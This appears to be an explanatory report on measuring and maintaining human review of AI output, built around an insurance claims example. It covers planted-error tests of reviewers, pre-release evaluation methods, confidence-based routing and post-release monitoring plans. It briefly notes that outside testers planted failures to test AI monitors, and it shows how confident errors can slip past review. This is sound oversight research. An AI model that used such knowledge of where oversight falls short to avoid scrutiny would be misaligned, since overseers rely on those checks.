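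A complete collapse shows up sooner. A handler who normally catches 60% of planted errors has a 1% chance of missing any given five in a row. But over 50 planted errors, she has about a one-in-four chance of such a streak somewhere, so a streak is a reason to look at her recent files, not proof that she has stopped reading.

### Telling inattention from lack of skill

A handler may miss a planted error because she skimmed the draft, trusted it too much, or didn't know the right answer. Two companion tests help distinguish these causes.

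In the first, she records her own decision before the software shows her the draft. Suppose she does this for 50 planted errors. She decides 40 of the claims correctly on her own but changes eight of those answers to match the wrong draft, and she never corrects the other ten. She therefore misses eight errors because she deferred to the draft and ten because she didn't know the right answer. This distinction was possible in the kidney trial described earlier because the clinicians wrote down their diagnoses first.

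Asking a claims handler to decide before she sees the model's answer also changes the behaviour being measured. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* cites an experiment by Buçinca and colleagues in which people relied less on a machine when they had to form a judgement before seeing its answer. A handler who decides first may therefore catch more errors than she usually does, and she loses much of the time the tool was supposed to save. An insurer could limit the lost time by asking for a prior decision on only a random 5% of claims. Even where nobody knows the right answer, a senior colleague could usefully read the cases in which she and the model disagree.

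In the second test, the handler works without the AI. Every few months she decides some closed claims from scratch, and the insurer compares her decisions with those of senior handlers. If she does as well as before but catches fewer planted errors, her attention or her trust in the tool has probably changed. If both results fall, she may be losing the skill. The insurer needs a score from before the tool was introduced for comparison, and a test of 20 claims will reveal only a large decline. She also knows she is being tested, so the result reflects her best work.

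*Builder, Defender, Breaker* lists both tests among its indicators of competent human review. The paper is about software security, but most of the indicators apply to other work.

| Condition | Indicator | In the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Competence | Unaided catch rate on planted faults, measured periodically | The handler checks or decides claims without the tool's help |
| Vigilance | Catch rate on planted faults over time | Her rate falls from 60% in spring to 40% in autumn |
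| Judgement before the verdict | Share of decisions with a prior record, and how often the two disagree | She enters "pay" or "refuse" before the draft appears |
| Information | Decision records with missing fields | The draft arrives without the policy clause it relies on |
| Independence | Reporting lines | She doesn't answer to the team that runs the tool |
| Authority to halt | Time taken to stop the system in a drill | The office finds out how long it takes to stop every letter |

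The paper reports no experiment, so it is still unclear whether an office that did well on all six would send fewer wrong letters.

### Objections

Staff may learn to recognise planted errors. An odd reference number or a phrase the model never uses could reveal that a claims draft is a test, and handlers can warn each other. However, no radiologist in the hospital study reported recognising a test case. The airport results suggest that a few poorly disguised tests inflate the score only slightly. Reusing the same tests for years is riskier, and *Builder, Defender, Breaker* recommends keeping test sets confidential and rotating them.

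Planting errors in 1% of cases adds only about 1% to the reviewing workload. Most of the work is in writing and checking the errors. Evans and colleagues describe the process of making their cases as challenging and ad hoc, because each case needed an invented identity with a matching history and records. The same set of 50 errors could be used to test ten handlers if they didn't discuss the errors with each other.

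In a hospital, the safety objection is much more serious. A patient could receive a false drug dose planted in their real chart, or a colleague could act on it, before anyone removed it. Fictitious patients avoid most of this danger, but a radiologist still spends time on them while real patients wait. Where a tool's output takes effect before anyone can stop it, a simulation is the only responsible place to plant an error.

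Secret tests may also damage trust. The radiologists in the hospital study all gave written consent, and the airport screeners knew about the projected threats, but neither group knew which cases were tests. An insurer could be equally open about the programme and about who sees the results. Some airports reward or penalise screeners according to their scores, which gives them a reason to look for fake-looking images instead of weapons.

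The hardest objection to answer is that planting errors makes people more alert. In *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026), 102 students looked for a letter T among Ls. When the researchers scattered extra trials with a known T among the real ones, or grouped them in the middle, students found more of the real Ts without raising more false alarms. Further experiments suggested that the extra trials worked by making targets seem more common, and that they helped mainly with targets like the planted ones. A handler who keeps seeing planted storm claims may therefore get better at spotting errors in storm claims but not in theft claims.

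This interference is greatest when the model rarely makes mistakes. If the model errs on 1% of drafts, planting errors in another 1% doubles the number of wrong drafts the handler sees, and her measured catch rate may be well above what it was before the test. If the model errs on 10% of drafts, planting errors in another 1% hardly changes what she sees.

An organisation might keep planting errors to make reviewers more alert. Hopkin reports in *Baggage Screeners Detect Danger Better with More Danger to Detect* that airport screeners who had just seen a run of frequent threats stayed better at finding them when threats became rare again. But Chen and Howe say such effects fade within a few dozen trials. When they kept targets frequent throughout a simulated breast-screening task, people found more targets but also raised more false alarms, with no convincing improvement in telling targets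 from non-targets. If a model errs on 1% of drafts, raising the handler's catch rate from 60% to 80% would prevent two wrong letters in 1,000. If her false override rate also rose from 2% to 3%, she would spoil about ten more correct drafts.

The insurer can measure the effect by planting errors for a random half of its handlers and counting how many real mistakes each half corrects. If the tested half corrects noticeably more, its scores on planted errors are too high to use as an estimate of how well the other half catches mistakes.

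### What organisations do now

Testing people with known cases is routine in some fields. Airports do it, and US clinical laboratories have to process samples whose results only the assessor knows. Most documented uses with AI tools are in research. The Pakistan trial planted errors in GPT-4o's advice to doctors, and the teaching-video study planted wrong ratings, but neither did so during live work. The hospital study comes closest, because radiologists read its mammograms as part of their job, with overlays from computer-aided detection software, an older kind of tool.

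Some employers use deliberate AI errors in training. A December 2026 column in Business Standard describes exercises in which loan officers receive a misleading risk recommendation, or managers receive a biased shortlist, and must find the problem and justify their response. The column doesn't name any organisation that does this. People in an exercise also expect errors, so their performance may not show how they review AI output in ordinary work.

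Planting errors to monitor staff who work with AI is still mainly a proposal. *Human review*, guidance from the ICO, the UK's data regulator, lists "mystery shopping" with deliberately misleading information as an optional way to check that reviewers' input is meaningful. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha et al., 2026) proposes that AI companies report the share of planted flaws that get past both their AI monitors and their human reviewers. Outside testers have planted failures to test the monitors at Anthropic and OpenAI, but neither company has published a comparable test of the people who review what the monitors flag.

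## Deciding before release how much human review a workflow needs

The insurer can work out which drafts the handler needs to see once it has estimates of how often the model makes mistakes, how many wrong drafts she corrects and how many good ones she spoils. Three methods from 2026 would determine this before a tool is released, by testing the AI and its review arrangement together.

### Making the reviewer part of the test

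Ali, Siddiqui and Zahid (2026), in *EnterpriseVal*, define the system under test as

σ = ⟨M, P, Φ, U, Γ, H⟩

where M is the model, P its instructions, Φ the way it retrieves documents and keeps memory, U its tools and permissions, Γ the safeguards and logging, and H the human roles, checkpoints and escalation rules. Because H is part of σ, two offices that run the same model with different review rules have different systems. A change to any part calls for a new evaluation. If the insurer starts letting handlers approve drafts in batches of ten, it has to test again, even though the model is the same.

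The organisation supplies a sample of its own tasks, the documents the AI may use and expert answers. It rates how independently the system acts, from 0 to 4, and how much harm a mistake could do, from 1 to 4. The average of the two, rounded up, sets how thorough the evaluation must be. The claims tool scores 1 for independence because it only drafts, and 4 for harm because a wrong refusal harms a customer, so its overall level is 3. At that level the insurer must run each test claim at least four times and count how often all four drafts are right.

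An AI judge then scores every output, and at least two experts score a random subset. The experts' scores are used to correct the judge's. Suppose the judge marks 4% of 1,000 drafts wrong. In a random sample of 100 from the full set, the judge marks three wrong and the experts mark five. That difference is two percentage points, so the corrected estimate is 6%.

Each measure has a minimum and a target, which managers and risk staff agree before they see any results. If the pessimistic end of a confidence interval falls short of the minimum on any measure, the organisation rejects the system. If every measure clears its target, the organisation can expand use. Anything in between means a restricted release with extra review. The evaluation also produces an estimate of the system's yearly value, in which the rate of errors that reach a decision is roughly

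model's error rate × (1 − reviewer's catch rate)

A manager who wants to save money by shortening review therefore has to count the mistakes that hurried reviewers would miss. But the formula leaves out the errors that reviewers introduce into good drafts. In the earlier example of a model that errs on 1% of claims, it predicts 4 wrong letters per 1,000, when including those errors would give 24. *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition* (2026), a theoretical paper, lists wrongly changed outputs among the things to measure but measures none of them. The value formula in *EnterpriseVal* also subtracts review time twice.

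Most of the method is still a proposal. Ali and colleagues label their claims as established, documented, proposed or hypothetical, and the documented part is a pilot with three workflows at a global bank.

| What the method requires | What happened in the pilot |
|---|---|
| Decisions based on confidence intervals | Nobody recorded sample sizes, intervals or how far graders agreed |
| A catch rate from planted defects | Nobody measured one |
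| Timed work with and without the tool | Staff estimated the hours for ten documents |
| Repeated runs of each task | The pilot reported none |

The best evidence comes from drafting credit memos, where human graders found that 1.6% of sentences from Gemini 2.5 and 3.2% from Llama 4 lacked support in the source documents, both within the 5% target. On another measure, Gemini scored exactly 80% where the target was more than 80%, which would have restricted its release. Ali and colleagues point out that the difference between 80% and more than 80% means nothing without a confidence interval. In another workflow, staff estimated that rewriting a bank procedure took 27.4 hours by hand and 2.9 hours with AI, but nobody checked whether the AI had dropped a regulatory step.

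The pilot shows that bank staff can agree on thresholds and grade drafts against them, but it never tested the reviewers, so it does not show that including them in the evaluation leads to better decisions. Ali and colleagues predict that reviewers of fluent, well-cited drafts catch fewer than 70% of defects, and that the rate falls as the drafts improve.

### How much review a target requires

The earlier example of two AI systems that were almost equally accurate but needed different amounts of review comes from *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). Its method, READY, starts from a target for the share of cases that must come out right, then looks for the cheapest review rule that meets it. The organisation provides test cases with known answers, a set of possible review rules, the costs, and a figure for how often human review succeeds.

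In the version they tested, the AI finishes a case and states how confident it is. The organisation accepts the answer if the confidence is above a threshold and sends it to a person otherwise. If c is the share of cases accepted without review, a the share of those that are right, and h the share of reviewed cases that end up right, then

reliability = ca + (1 − c)h

Chatrath and colleagues chose each threshold on half the cases, fixed it, and applied it to the other half. A rule passed only if the lower 95% confidence bound on its reliability reached the target. The threshold that needs the least human review on the first half often does well there partly by chance, so they aimed five points above the target when choosing. With this margin, 95% of rules passed across the targets they tried, compared with 46% without it.

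They ran 16 AI systems on 750 clinical audit cases. A typical case asked whether an intensive care patient had developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. Working alone, GPT-5.4 got 72.8% right and Claude Sonnet 5 got 72.5%. Meeting a target of 76% required people to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 and 29.6% with Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5's stated confidence was better at separating its right answers from its wrong ones. About 84% of the answers that Sonnet 5's rule accepted without review were right, compared with 78% for GPT-5.4.

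No clinician reviewed these cases. Chatrath and colleagues assumed that review would be correct 90% of the time, and the gap between the two systems depends heavily on that figure.

| Assumed success of human review | Review needed, GPT-5.4 | Review needed, Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 68.8% | 41.6% |
| 85% | 49.9% | 29.6% |
| 90% | 39.2% | 29.6% |
| 95% | 29.3% | 25.6% |
| 100% | 27.2% | 25.6% |

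The two systems need almost the same amount of review when reviewers are perfect, but GPT-5.4 needs much more than the other system when reviewers get 80% right. A buyer who doesn't know how accurate its own reviewers are can't tell which row applies.

The assumption that 90% of reviewed answers end up right may be too high. If GPT-5.4 was as accurate on the second half of the cases as on the first, about 64% of the answers it sent for review were already right. A reviewer with the claims handler's rates, who corrects 60% of wrong answers and makes 2% of right ones wrong, would bring that to about 85%. To reach 90%, she would have to correct about three quarters of the wrong answers. GPT-5.4's rule would still pass with her, since it requires only 80.5% of reviewed answers to end up right, but it would fail with a reviewer who approved every answer unchanged. The calculation also assumes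 that reviewers succeed equally often whichever cases they receive, although a stricter rule may send them harder ones.

Three other systems show how a simple comparison can mislead. GLM-5.2 needed the least review, 10.9%, but it failed because the lower bound on its estimated reliability of 76.2% was 72.5%. Gemini 3.1 Pro gave five different confidence values, and no usable threshold met the target, so people would have had to review everything. Qwen 3.7 Plus had the most informative confidence of all 16 systems but still needed 61.9% review, because its nearest available threshold overshot the target by 11 points.

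The amount of review needed also depends on what counts as success. The AI made a disqualifying error in its method in 21.9% of runs, sometimes while reaching the right verdict. When Chatrath and colleagues counted those runs as failures, the average share of cases needing review rose from 53.0% to 69.8%. An insurer would likewise have to decide whether to count a draft as a failure if it correctly refuses a claim but gives the wrong reason.

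A target of 76% is low for most offices, and better AI alone would not raise it very far here. The accepted answers were at most 90% right at every threshold, and the same limit was assumed for the reviewed answers, so no rule could get more than 90% of answers right.

### A guarantee for answers that nobody reviews

Cho and Sun (2026), in *Principled Human–AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, do not assume that a confidence score is reliable. In their workflow, one AI system writes an answer and a second, the verifier, scores it from 0 to 1 and gives feedback for another attempt. A release rule combines a minimum score with a limit on attempts. For example, the insurer might send the first draft that scores at least 0.95 within three attempts, and give the claim to a handler if none does.

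The insurer lists several such rules. It then sets α, the highest error rate it will tolerate among released answers, and δ, the chance it will accept of adopting a rule that exceeds α. For each claim in a pilot, it picks one of the minimum scores at random and runs the tool until a draft meets that score or the attempts run out. An expert judges each draft that meets the score. After a fixed number of judgements, the insurer tests every rule against α and adopts the one that releases the most answers among those that pass. If no rule passes, experts keep handling every claim.

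The guarantee is that

P(error rate among released answers ≤ α) ≥ 1 − δ

With α at 5% and δ at 10%, at least nine in ten pilots would end either with a rule whose long-run error rate is at most 5% or with no automatic release. This is a finite-sample guarantee, meaning that it holds for a pilot of any size, and it holds even if the verifier's scores are poor. However, a small pilot will usually end with no automatic release.

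The guarantee holds only if future claims resemble the pilot claims, both AI systems stay the same, and the experts are right. It therefore no longer holds after a vendor updates either system. It doesn't cover the claims that go to the handler, whose mistakes the insurer has to measure separately. It also doesn't limit the error rate for any particular kind of claim, so storm claims could have a 15% error rate while the average stayed below 5%.

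Suppose an insurer tests a single rule in a pilot, and experts find no mistakes in 45 released drafts. If the true error rate were 5%, the chance of that would be 0.95⁴⁵, or 9.9%. This is below 10%, so the insurer can approve the rule. With one mistake it would need 77 drafts, and with two it would need 105. Testing more rules makes it more likely that a bad one passes by luck, so the standard gets stricter. If the pilot tested three minimum scores and up to ten attempts, a rule that allows all ten attempts would need 88 drafts without a mistake to be sure of approval.

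These figures depend on how many mistakes the experts happen to find. Cho and Sun also work out how many judgements any method must collect if it is to keep the guarantee and reliably find a rule that automates enough work. Let Δ be the gap between the tolerance and the rule's true error rate, and η the acceptable chance of missing the automation goal. The number of judgements must be at least proportional to

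(log(1/δ) + log(1/η)) / Δ²

so halving the gap roughly quadruples the work. Their proof also gives an explicit minimum. For the values used here it is

n ≥ D(1 − η, δ) / D(α − Δ, α), where D(u, v) = u ln(u/v) + (1 − u) ln((1 − u)/(1 − v))

With α at 5%, δ and η at 10% and a true error rate of 3%, the top of the fraction is 1.758 and the bottom is 0.00488, which gives 360.

| True error rate of the rule | Fewest judgements possible with any method | Rough number for the simple test of one rule |
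|---|---|---|
| 2.5% | 220 | 400 |
| 3% | 360 | 670 |
| 4% | 1,560 | 2,900 |

Running the AI more often does not reduce these numbers, because its records show how many drafts pass the verifier, not how many are correct.

Cho and Sun tested the method on 8,495 questions about financial reports. The AI's accuracy rose from 53.6% on the first attempt to 88.7% on the tenth. Trusting high verifier scores did not work well. Releasing an answer after five consecutive scores of at least 0.95 automated 76.9% of questions, but 5.72% of those answers were wrong, above the 5% limit. Requiring three consecutive perfect scores met the limit but automated only 1.3% of questions.

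With the paper's own method, average automation rose from 2.50% after 1,000 expert judgements to 24.17% after 5,000, and about 1.2% of released answers were wrong. Each of the 30 simulated pilots either approved the same rule, which released 25% of questions, or approved none. Three approved it after 1,000 judgements, and 29 did after 5,000. The extra judgements made approval more likely but did not gradually extend what the AI could do alone.

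A rule that releases a quarter of cases without review saves 25 reviews per 100, so it takes 20,000 cases to offset the work of making 5,000 judgements. At 1,000 claims a month, that is 20 months, and the vendor will probably have updated the tool by then. The judgements add less work if handlers would have reviewed those drafts during the pilot anyway.

A low error rate in a test is often not enough for approval. On a set of harder questions, the best rule had an observed error rate of 1.48%, but none of the 30 pilots could justify approving it at the 5% limit, even with 800 judgements. *VERA-8B* (2026) describes a system for assessing audit risk that handled 258 of 310 company filings without review and got 1.94% of them wrong. That evidence did not meet its developers' requirements for a certificate.

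### Sending only the low-confidence cases to people

Many organisations would rather skip the pilot and have people review only the outputs the AI is unsure about. Suppose the model again gets 100 of 1,000 drafts wrong, and the handler sees only the 300 with the lowest confidence. She corrects 60% of the wrong drafts she sees and introduces errors into 2% of the right ones.

| What she reviews | Wrong drafts among them | Wrong letters sent |
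|---|---|---|
| All 1,000 drafts | 100 | 58 |
| 300 drafts, with an informative confidence score | 60 | 69 |
| 300 drafts, with an uninformative score | 30 | 87 |
| None | 0 | 100 |

With an informative score, she prevents about three quarters as many wrong letters as she would with full review, while doing 30% of the reading. She might also catch a larger share of the errors, since a fifth of the drafts she sees are now wrong instead of a tenth, and people find more errors when errors are common. If her catch rate rose to 80%, the insurer would send 57 wrong letters, about the same as with full review. But better reviewing can't stop the 40 wrong drafts that went out with high confidence, because she doesn't see them.

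The tool will probably make some mistakes with high confidence. For example, if it has loaded last year's policy limits, nothing in the claim file looks doubtful, and the tool's confidence may be as high as usual.

In some workflows, a system's confidence is almost no guide to whether it is correct. *Trace2Policy* (2026) reports on a system for deciding appeals that gave "high" confidence to 72 of 103 correct decisions and 23 of 36 wrong ones. A reviewer who checked every decision with lower confidence would read 44 cases and see only 13 of the 36 mistakes. The worst figures come from *Who Pays for Efficient Inference?* (2026), where three small models taking a hard multilingual test were wrong on between 63% and 86% of the answers in their most confident fifth.

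A confidence score can also be well calibrated but useless for choosing which drafts to review. A score is *calibrated* if, for instance, 80% of the answers it rates at 80% are correct. A tool that is right 80% of the time and reports 80% confidence on every draft is perfectly calibrated, but gives the insurer no way to tell which drafts need review. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, found a similar problem when they asked a small language model to rate its own answers. The ratings were fairly well calibrated but took only eight different values across 10,705 answers. Accepting everything rated above 50% let through almost every answer, and 82% of those were correct, hardly better than the 80% for all answers.

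They measured usefulness as the chance that a right answer scores higher than a wrong one, so guessing would get 0.5. The model's own ratings came close to 0.5. A simple predictor they trained on the model's internal activity reached 0.88, although it did less well on new kinds of questions. A company that rents a model over the internet usually can't see that activity, but a predictor using only the text of the question and answer reached 0.80.

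A result from one small model is weak evidence about the best current ones, but the 16 larger systems in the READY tests scored only between 0.56 and 0.71 on the same measure. Routing cases by confidence can work much better on other tasks. In *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (2026), a quick AI grader passes doubtful cases to a slower one. The quick grader made 1,523 mistakes that the slower one would have fixed, and confidence routing passed on all but 64 of them. So the insurer has to test the confidence score on its own claims before relying on it.

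The organization also has to decide which error rate to limit. Cho and Sun limit the share of released answers that are wrong. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) limits the share of wrong answers that escape review. If the model errs on 1% of claims, releasing every draft unread meets a 5% limit on wrong answers among those released, but every mistake escapes review. The second limit would be better for an insurer that worries most about a few ruinous refusals. It is also harder to meet, because people have to review nearly all of the rare mistakes.

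Reviewers can find confident mistakes only if they read some of the drafts that nobody flagged. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends sampling both flagged and unflagged cases after release. This sampling uses up some of the time that automation saved. *When Can Fraud Operations Authorize Automation?* (2026) calculated how much people would need to review in three sets of past transactions. The system could handle 84.4%, 67.4% and 81.3% of the transactions alone, which suggests that people would review about 16%, 33% and 19%. With random checks on automated decisions included, people reviewed 24.1%, 46.0% and 43.1%.

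### Whether to remove the reviewer

When the model errs on only 1% of claims, removing the handler in that example would prevent 14 wrong letters a month. It would also save almost a full salary, because she needs 20 working days to read 1,000 drafts.

Research on people working with AI gives this argument some support. In the 2026 analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues, people with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The AI's lead over people was widest in tasks that involve making a decision, as approving or refusing a claim does. *Humanwashing* (2026) adds that organisations often present a "human in the loop" as a guarantee of oversight and better results, though it guarantees neither. On this view, a reviewer who adds errors does further harm because her signature reassures customers.

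Whether removing the handler is the right response depends on why she adds errors. *A Bayesian Framework for Human-AI Collaboration* (2026) presents a mathematical model of a person who sees an AI's opinion before deciding. Above a certain level of AI ability, the AI alone does better than the person with AI, but only because the person in the model treats the AI's opinion as independent of their own when both rest partly on the same evidence. For instance, if the handler and the tool have both misread the same police report, she may wrongly take their agreement as confirmation. A person who combined the two opinions correctly would always add something, however good the AI became. Real people may never manage this, but the model gives some reason to try a better screen or better training before removing them.

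One argument against removing human review is that someone has to answer for the decision. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises organisations to name the person who owns each decision that lets an AI's work take effect, because otherwise no one can settle a disputed case. Naming an owner doesn't require anyone to read every draft. A claims director who approved the release rule, saw the evidence for it and can suspend it is more accountable in practice than a handler who signs 50 letters a day under time pressure. The need for accountability therefore justifies naming an owner, but it justifies keeping a reviewer only where her judgement affects the result.

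A better reason to keep the handler is that she can catch rare failures. A tested error rate covers only the kinds of claim in the test. If an update makes the tool misread all ten boat claims that arrive each month, the overall error rate rises by only about one percentage point. A handler with a 60% chance of catching each mistake will almost certainly catch at least one. A random check of 5% of letters has only a 40% chance of including any boat claim. Her advantage shrinks if her attention has faded after months of good drafts, and correcting one draft helps the next customer only if she reports the pattern.

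*Assessing the Real-World Utility of Explainable AI for Arousal Diagnostics* (2025) examines how people use AI to mark brief awakenings in sleep recordings. People working with the AI typically did no better than the AI alone at marking individual awakenings. They often did better on the total counts that matter to doctors, particularly when the AI explained its output and they used the AI to check their work. An organisation that measured only individual awakenings would have concluded that people added nothing. The paper recommends keeping people involved, partly because they cope better with unusual cases.

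If the insurer keeps people only for unusual cases, it also has to give them regular practice. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* warns that putting someone's name on an escalation list does not preserve that person's skill.

Contestability means that the person affected by a decision can challenge it and have it reconsidered. An office without reviewers can still offer this by having a person decide every appeal afresh, and that person may check more carefully than someone approving a routine draft. But customers have to start the appeal themselves, so appeals protect only some of the customers that a good reviewer would have protected before the letter went out.

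These replies apply much more to refusals than to payments. If the tool wrongly pays a small claim, the insurer loses some money, but a wrong refusal can leave a family unable to repair its house. The insurer could let the tool pay small claims under a tested release rule and keep a handler for every refusal. She would then read far fewer drafts and could decide each refusal before seeing the tool's reasons. This works only if she makes refusals more accurate, and her average rates across all claims don't show whether she does. She might be excellent at spotting wrong refusals and wrongly override good drafts mainly on payments, or the reverse. The insurer needs separate catch and false override rates for refusals and payments before it decides which of them she should review.

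## Keeping a workflow under review after release

Suppose the insurer keeps having the handler review every draft for now. It based that decision on error rates that will go out of date when the vendor updates the model, a flood brings in unfamiliar claims, or the handler stops reading closely. To notice such changes, the insurer has to keep collecting the figures, assign someone to read them, and decide beforehand which results would make it change the workflow.

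### A review plan

Keyes, Callahan and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Deployed AI Systems in Health Care*, describe the framework that Stanford Health Care uses. Each plan names the measures, the dates for reviewing them, the person who has to act and what that person should do. The measures cover system integrity (whether the software runs and whether other IT changes have upset it), performance (whether it stays accurate as medical practice changes) and impact (whether clinicians and patients still benefit). A claims office could write a similar plan:

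| What the insurer records | Who reads it | How often | What triggers action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outages, and changes to the model, its instructions or the screen | IT lead | Daily | If drafting stops, handlers decide claims themselves. After a change, a senior handler checks extra claims. |
| Correct decisions on 200 random claims, beside the drafts and letters | Senior handler from another team | Monthly | Twenty or more wrong letters lead to a search for the cause. |
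| Share of planted errors that handlers correct | Safety team | Quarterly | A fall from 60% to below 40% leads to a look at workload, screen and training. |
| Total hours, including checking, rework and appeals | Operations manager | Quarterly | If the tool no longer saves time, the insurer redesigns the workflow or drops the tool. |
| Reports of strange decisions from handlers and customers | Safety team | Weekly | Two similar reports lead to a search for more. |

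The limit of twenty wrong letters allows for chance. If 5.8% of letters are usually wrong, a sample of 200 will contain about 12 wrong letters on average, and 20 or more by chance in about 1% of months. If the error rate doubled, the sample would reach the limit about 80% of the time. A lower limit would detect smaller changes but would also lead people to look for problems that don't exist.

Reports from users and customers belong in the plan, but according to *Towards Multi-Method Evaluation of AI in Health* (2026), complaints and serious incidents are unlikely to be enough by themselves. One reason, according to Joyce, Economou and Silcox (2026) in *AI Safety in Health Systems*, is that patients mostly can't see the AI, so they may not mention it when they report harm. Some health systems therefore have an AI specialist review every safety report that might involve an AI tool. Joyce and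 colleagues recommend a plan for pausing a tool in an emergency, and an oversight team that shares as few members as possible with the team running the tool.

Pausing a tool is safe only if people can do the work without it. In *Prospective Diagnostic Accuracy and Technical Feasibility of Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Rib Fracture Detection*, an overloaded processor stopped the software for 14 days, during which 3,610 X-ray studies arrived. The software was running alongside normal care, so radiologists worked as usual. In a similar outage, an insurer whose claims handlers no longer decided claims from scratch would have had a backlog and more mistakes.

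How often people should read individual outputs depends on the potential harm and the budget. A trial protocol, *Effect of an artificial intelligence health education accurately linking system on self-management*, sets a demanding schedule for an AI system that answers heart patients' questions. Researchers read every log daily, two clinical experts score a random 20% of answers each week, a third settles their disagreements, and the team updates the system weekly. Few offices could afford that schedule, and *Beyond Time Saved* suggests a lighter routine for AI-written medical notes, in which clinicians write their own short version of about one note in 20 before they see the AI's.

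### Conditions that take time to check

A monthly sample of letters wouldn't reveal that junior handlers had stopped learning. *When Does AI Augment Work?*, a white paper from the CIVIC-AI 2026 workshop, tries to cover slow changes like this as well as immediate ones. It proposes six conditions that a workflow should meet before anyone describes the AI as augmenting people's work. An organisation can check three of them at launch and at periodic reviews, but it has to observe the workers repeatedly to check the other three.

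| Condition | When to check | Question for the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| Durable net value | At launch and periodically | Does the tool still pay off after counting review, rework and appeals? |
| Meaningful human control | At launch and periodically | Can handlers spot a wrong draft, reject it and keep working if the tool fails? |
| Clear accountability and recovery | At launch and periodically | Does someone have to put each wrong letter right? |
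| Deepening learning | Repeatedly over time | Are juniors getting better at judging claims? |
| Career pathways | Repeatedly over time | Do juniors still become senior handlers? |
| Job purpose | Repeatedly over time | Do handlers still have interesting work and some say in it? |

The two groups of conditions depend on each other, because an office whose juniors never learn to judge claims will eventually lose control even if its procedures never change.

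The white paper proposes collecting the evidence in a *workflow record*. It describes how people did the work before the tool, what the AI may do on its own, where people review or override it, and how the office handles unusual cases and outages. It also lists significant errors, any actions the AI took without approval, the total effort including checking and repair, and effects on workers' skills and careers. The insurer should write the description of the old workflow early, because nobody can time that work once it has gone.

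The record also needs to include details that users can't see. *From principles to practice* (Liu, Chen and Ko, 2026) describes a tool at Chi Mei Medical Center in Taiwan that warns of low blood pressure during dialysis. The model's threshold for high risk is a score of about 0.36, but the dashboard rescales the scores so that the threshold appears as 0.50. If engineers moved the model's threshold and rescaled the display to match, clinicians would still see a threshold of 0.50, although the tool would be flagging different patients.

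The white paper's worked example is survey research. An AI interviewer rewords questions, asks follow-ups and does a first sort of the answers. Researchers decide what the survey is for, write the initial questions and approve the final coding. Because the AI can change the wording, two people whose answers appear under the same heading may have answered different questions. The researchers therefore record each interview's path and compare it with the approved questionnaire. The white paper suggests a pilot that compares the AI interviewer with a human one and with a fixed questionnaire, on measures such as completion rates, review time and disagreement over coding. The organisers would also track the researchers' own coding skills over time.

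This proposal came out of workshop discussions, and nobody has tested its six conditions together. The white paper leaves thresholds to each sector and gives no rule for weighing one condition against another. For example, if the insurer has juniors decide simple claims by hand, they learn more but the tool saves less time. Existing statistics are also of limited use. In Singapore, 28.5% of firms reported using AI, and 70.7% of those reported higher productivity, but the figures don't capture all the work of checking and repairing the AI's output. The workflow record is the part an organisation could use now, because it helps even someone who rejects the definition of augmentation.

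### From one case to a pattern

A handler who corrects a draft protects one customer. Gaube and colleagues call this *real-time oversight*. In *systemic oversight*, people look across many cases and change the tool or the way staff work, to protect future customers. A further layer checks compliance with regulations and contracts. Their example of software that looks for bleeding in head scans shows how the first two differ:

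| Step | One scan | Many scans |
|---|---|---|
| Signals | The AI's flag, its confidence, and what the radiologist sees | Alert rates, clusters of overrides, incident reports, IT tickets, processing times |
| Interpretation | The radiologist compares the flag with the image, earlier scans and the patient's condition | Senior clinicians and safety staff separate chance variation from a real trend |
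| Timing | During the reading | Weekly or monthly, and after incidents or updates |
| Risk assessment | Could this output harm this patient? | Is the cause drift, unsuitable data, the screen, workload or poor training? |
| Response | Override the AI, get a second opinion, or alert the stroke team | Retrain the model, redesign alerts, change procedures or training, or suspend the tool |

If six radiologists each dismiss one false alarm caused by the same scanner, each has handled the alarm correctly and has no reason to think it matters. Someone who sees all six can have the scanner's settings checked, but only if the radiologists' corrections reach the safety team with enough detail to connect them. Gaube and colleagues warn that totals can also hide clinically important errors, and that staff may come to accept a recurring fault as normal.

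They tried their template on hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and head scans. In the hiring example, filling in the template exposed a risk that two people with formal oversight duties would each leave it to the other to act. These were exercises in describing oversight, so they don't show that the template reduces errors. The template also lists possible causes of a bad trend without giving a way to choose between them.

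### Diagnosing a problem from three readings

The insurer can narrow down the cause with three figures: the model's error rate, the handlers' catch rate and the share of finished letters that are wrong. Each month, a senior handler decides 200 random claims without seeing the drafts or the letters. The insurer compares her decisions with the drafts to get the model's error rate, and with the letters to get the share that are wrong. Only about 20 of the 200 drafts are wrong, too few to measure the catch rate precisely, so the insurer uses planted errors for that figure.

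| Model error | Catch rate | Wrong letters | Where to look |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60% | 5.8% | Starting point |
| 15% | 60% | 7.7% | The model, or a new mix of claims |
| 10% | 30% | 8.8% | The handlers, the screen or the workload |
| 5% | 22% | 5.8% | A better model and weaker review, which cancel out |
| 10% | 60% | 9.4% | Unclear |

An insurer that counted only wrong letters would notice nothing in the fourth row, even though it would be relying on the model far more than before and the next bad update would do more damage.

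When only the catch rate has fallen, the insurer needs to know whose rate fell and when. If one handler accounts for the drop, she may need help or training. If everyone's rate fell in the week the vendor moved the policy extract to a separate tab, the screen is the likely cause. If handlers miss more only on days with over 70 drafts, the likely cause is workload. A slow decline across the team on both quiet and busy days suggests fading attention or lost skill, and testing handlers without the tool can help show which. But if the new screen arrived at the start of the storm season, these figures can't show whether the screen or the workload caused the drop. The insurer could give a random half of the handlers the old screen back and see whether they catch more.

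In the last row, more letters are wrong even though the model and the catch rate haven't changed. Handlers may be spoiling 6% of good drafts instead of 2%. A fault may be occurring after they sign, such as a template inserting the wrong sum. Or the model may be making a new kind of mistake that is harder to spot than the planted ones. The senior handler can investigate by comparing each wrong letter in her sample with its draft and the signed decision. If the handler changed a correct draft, the handler introduced the error. If the handler signed the correct decision but the letter differs, the error came later. If the handler let a wrong draft through, the planted errors are probably too easy to spot.

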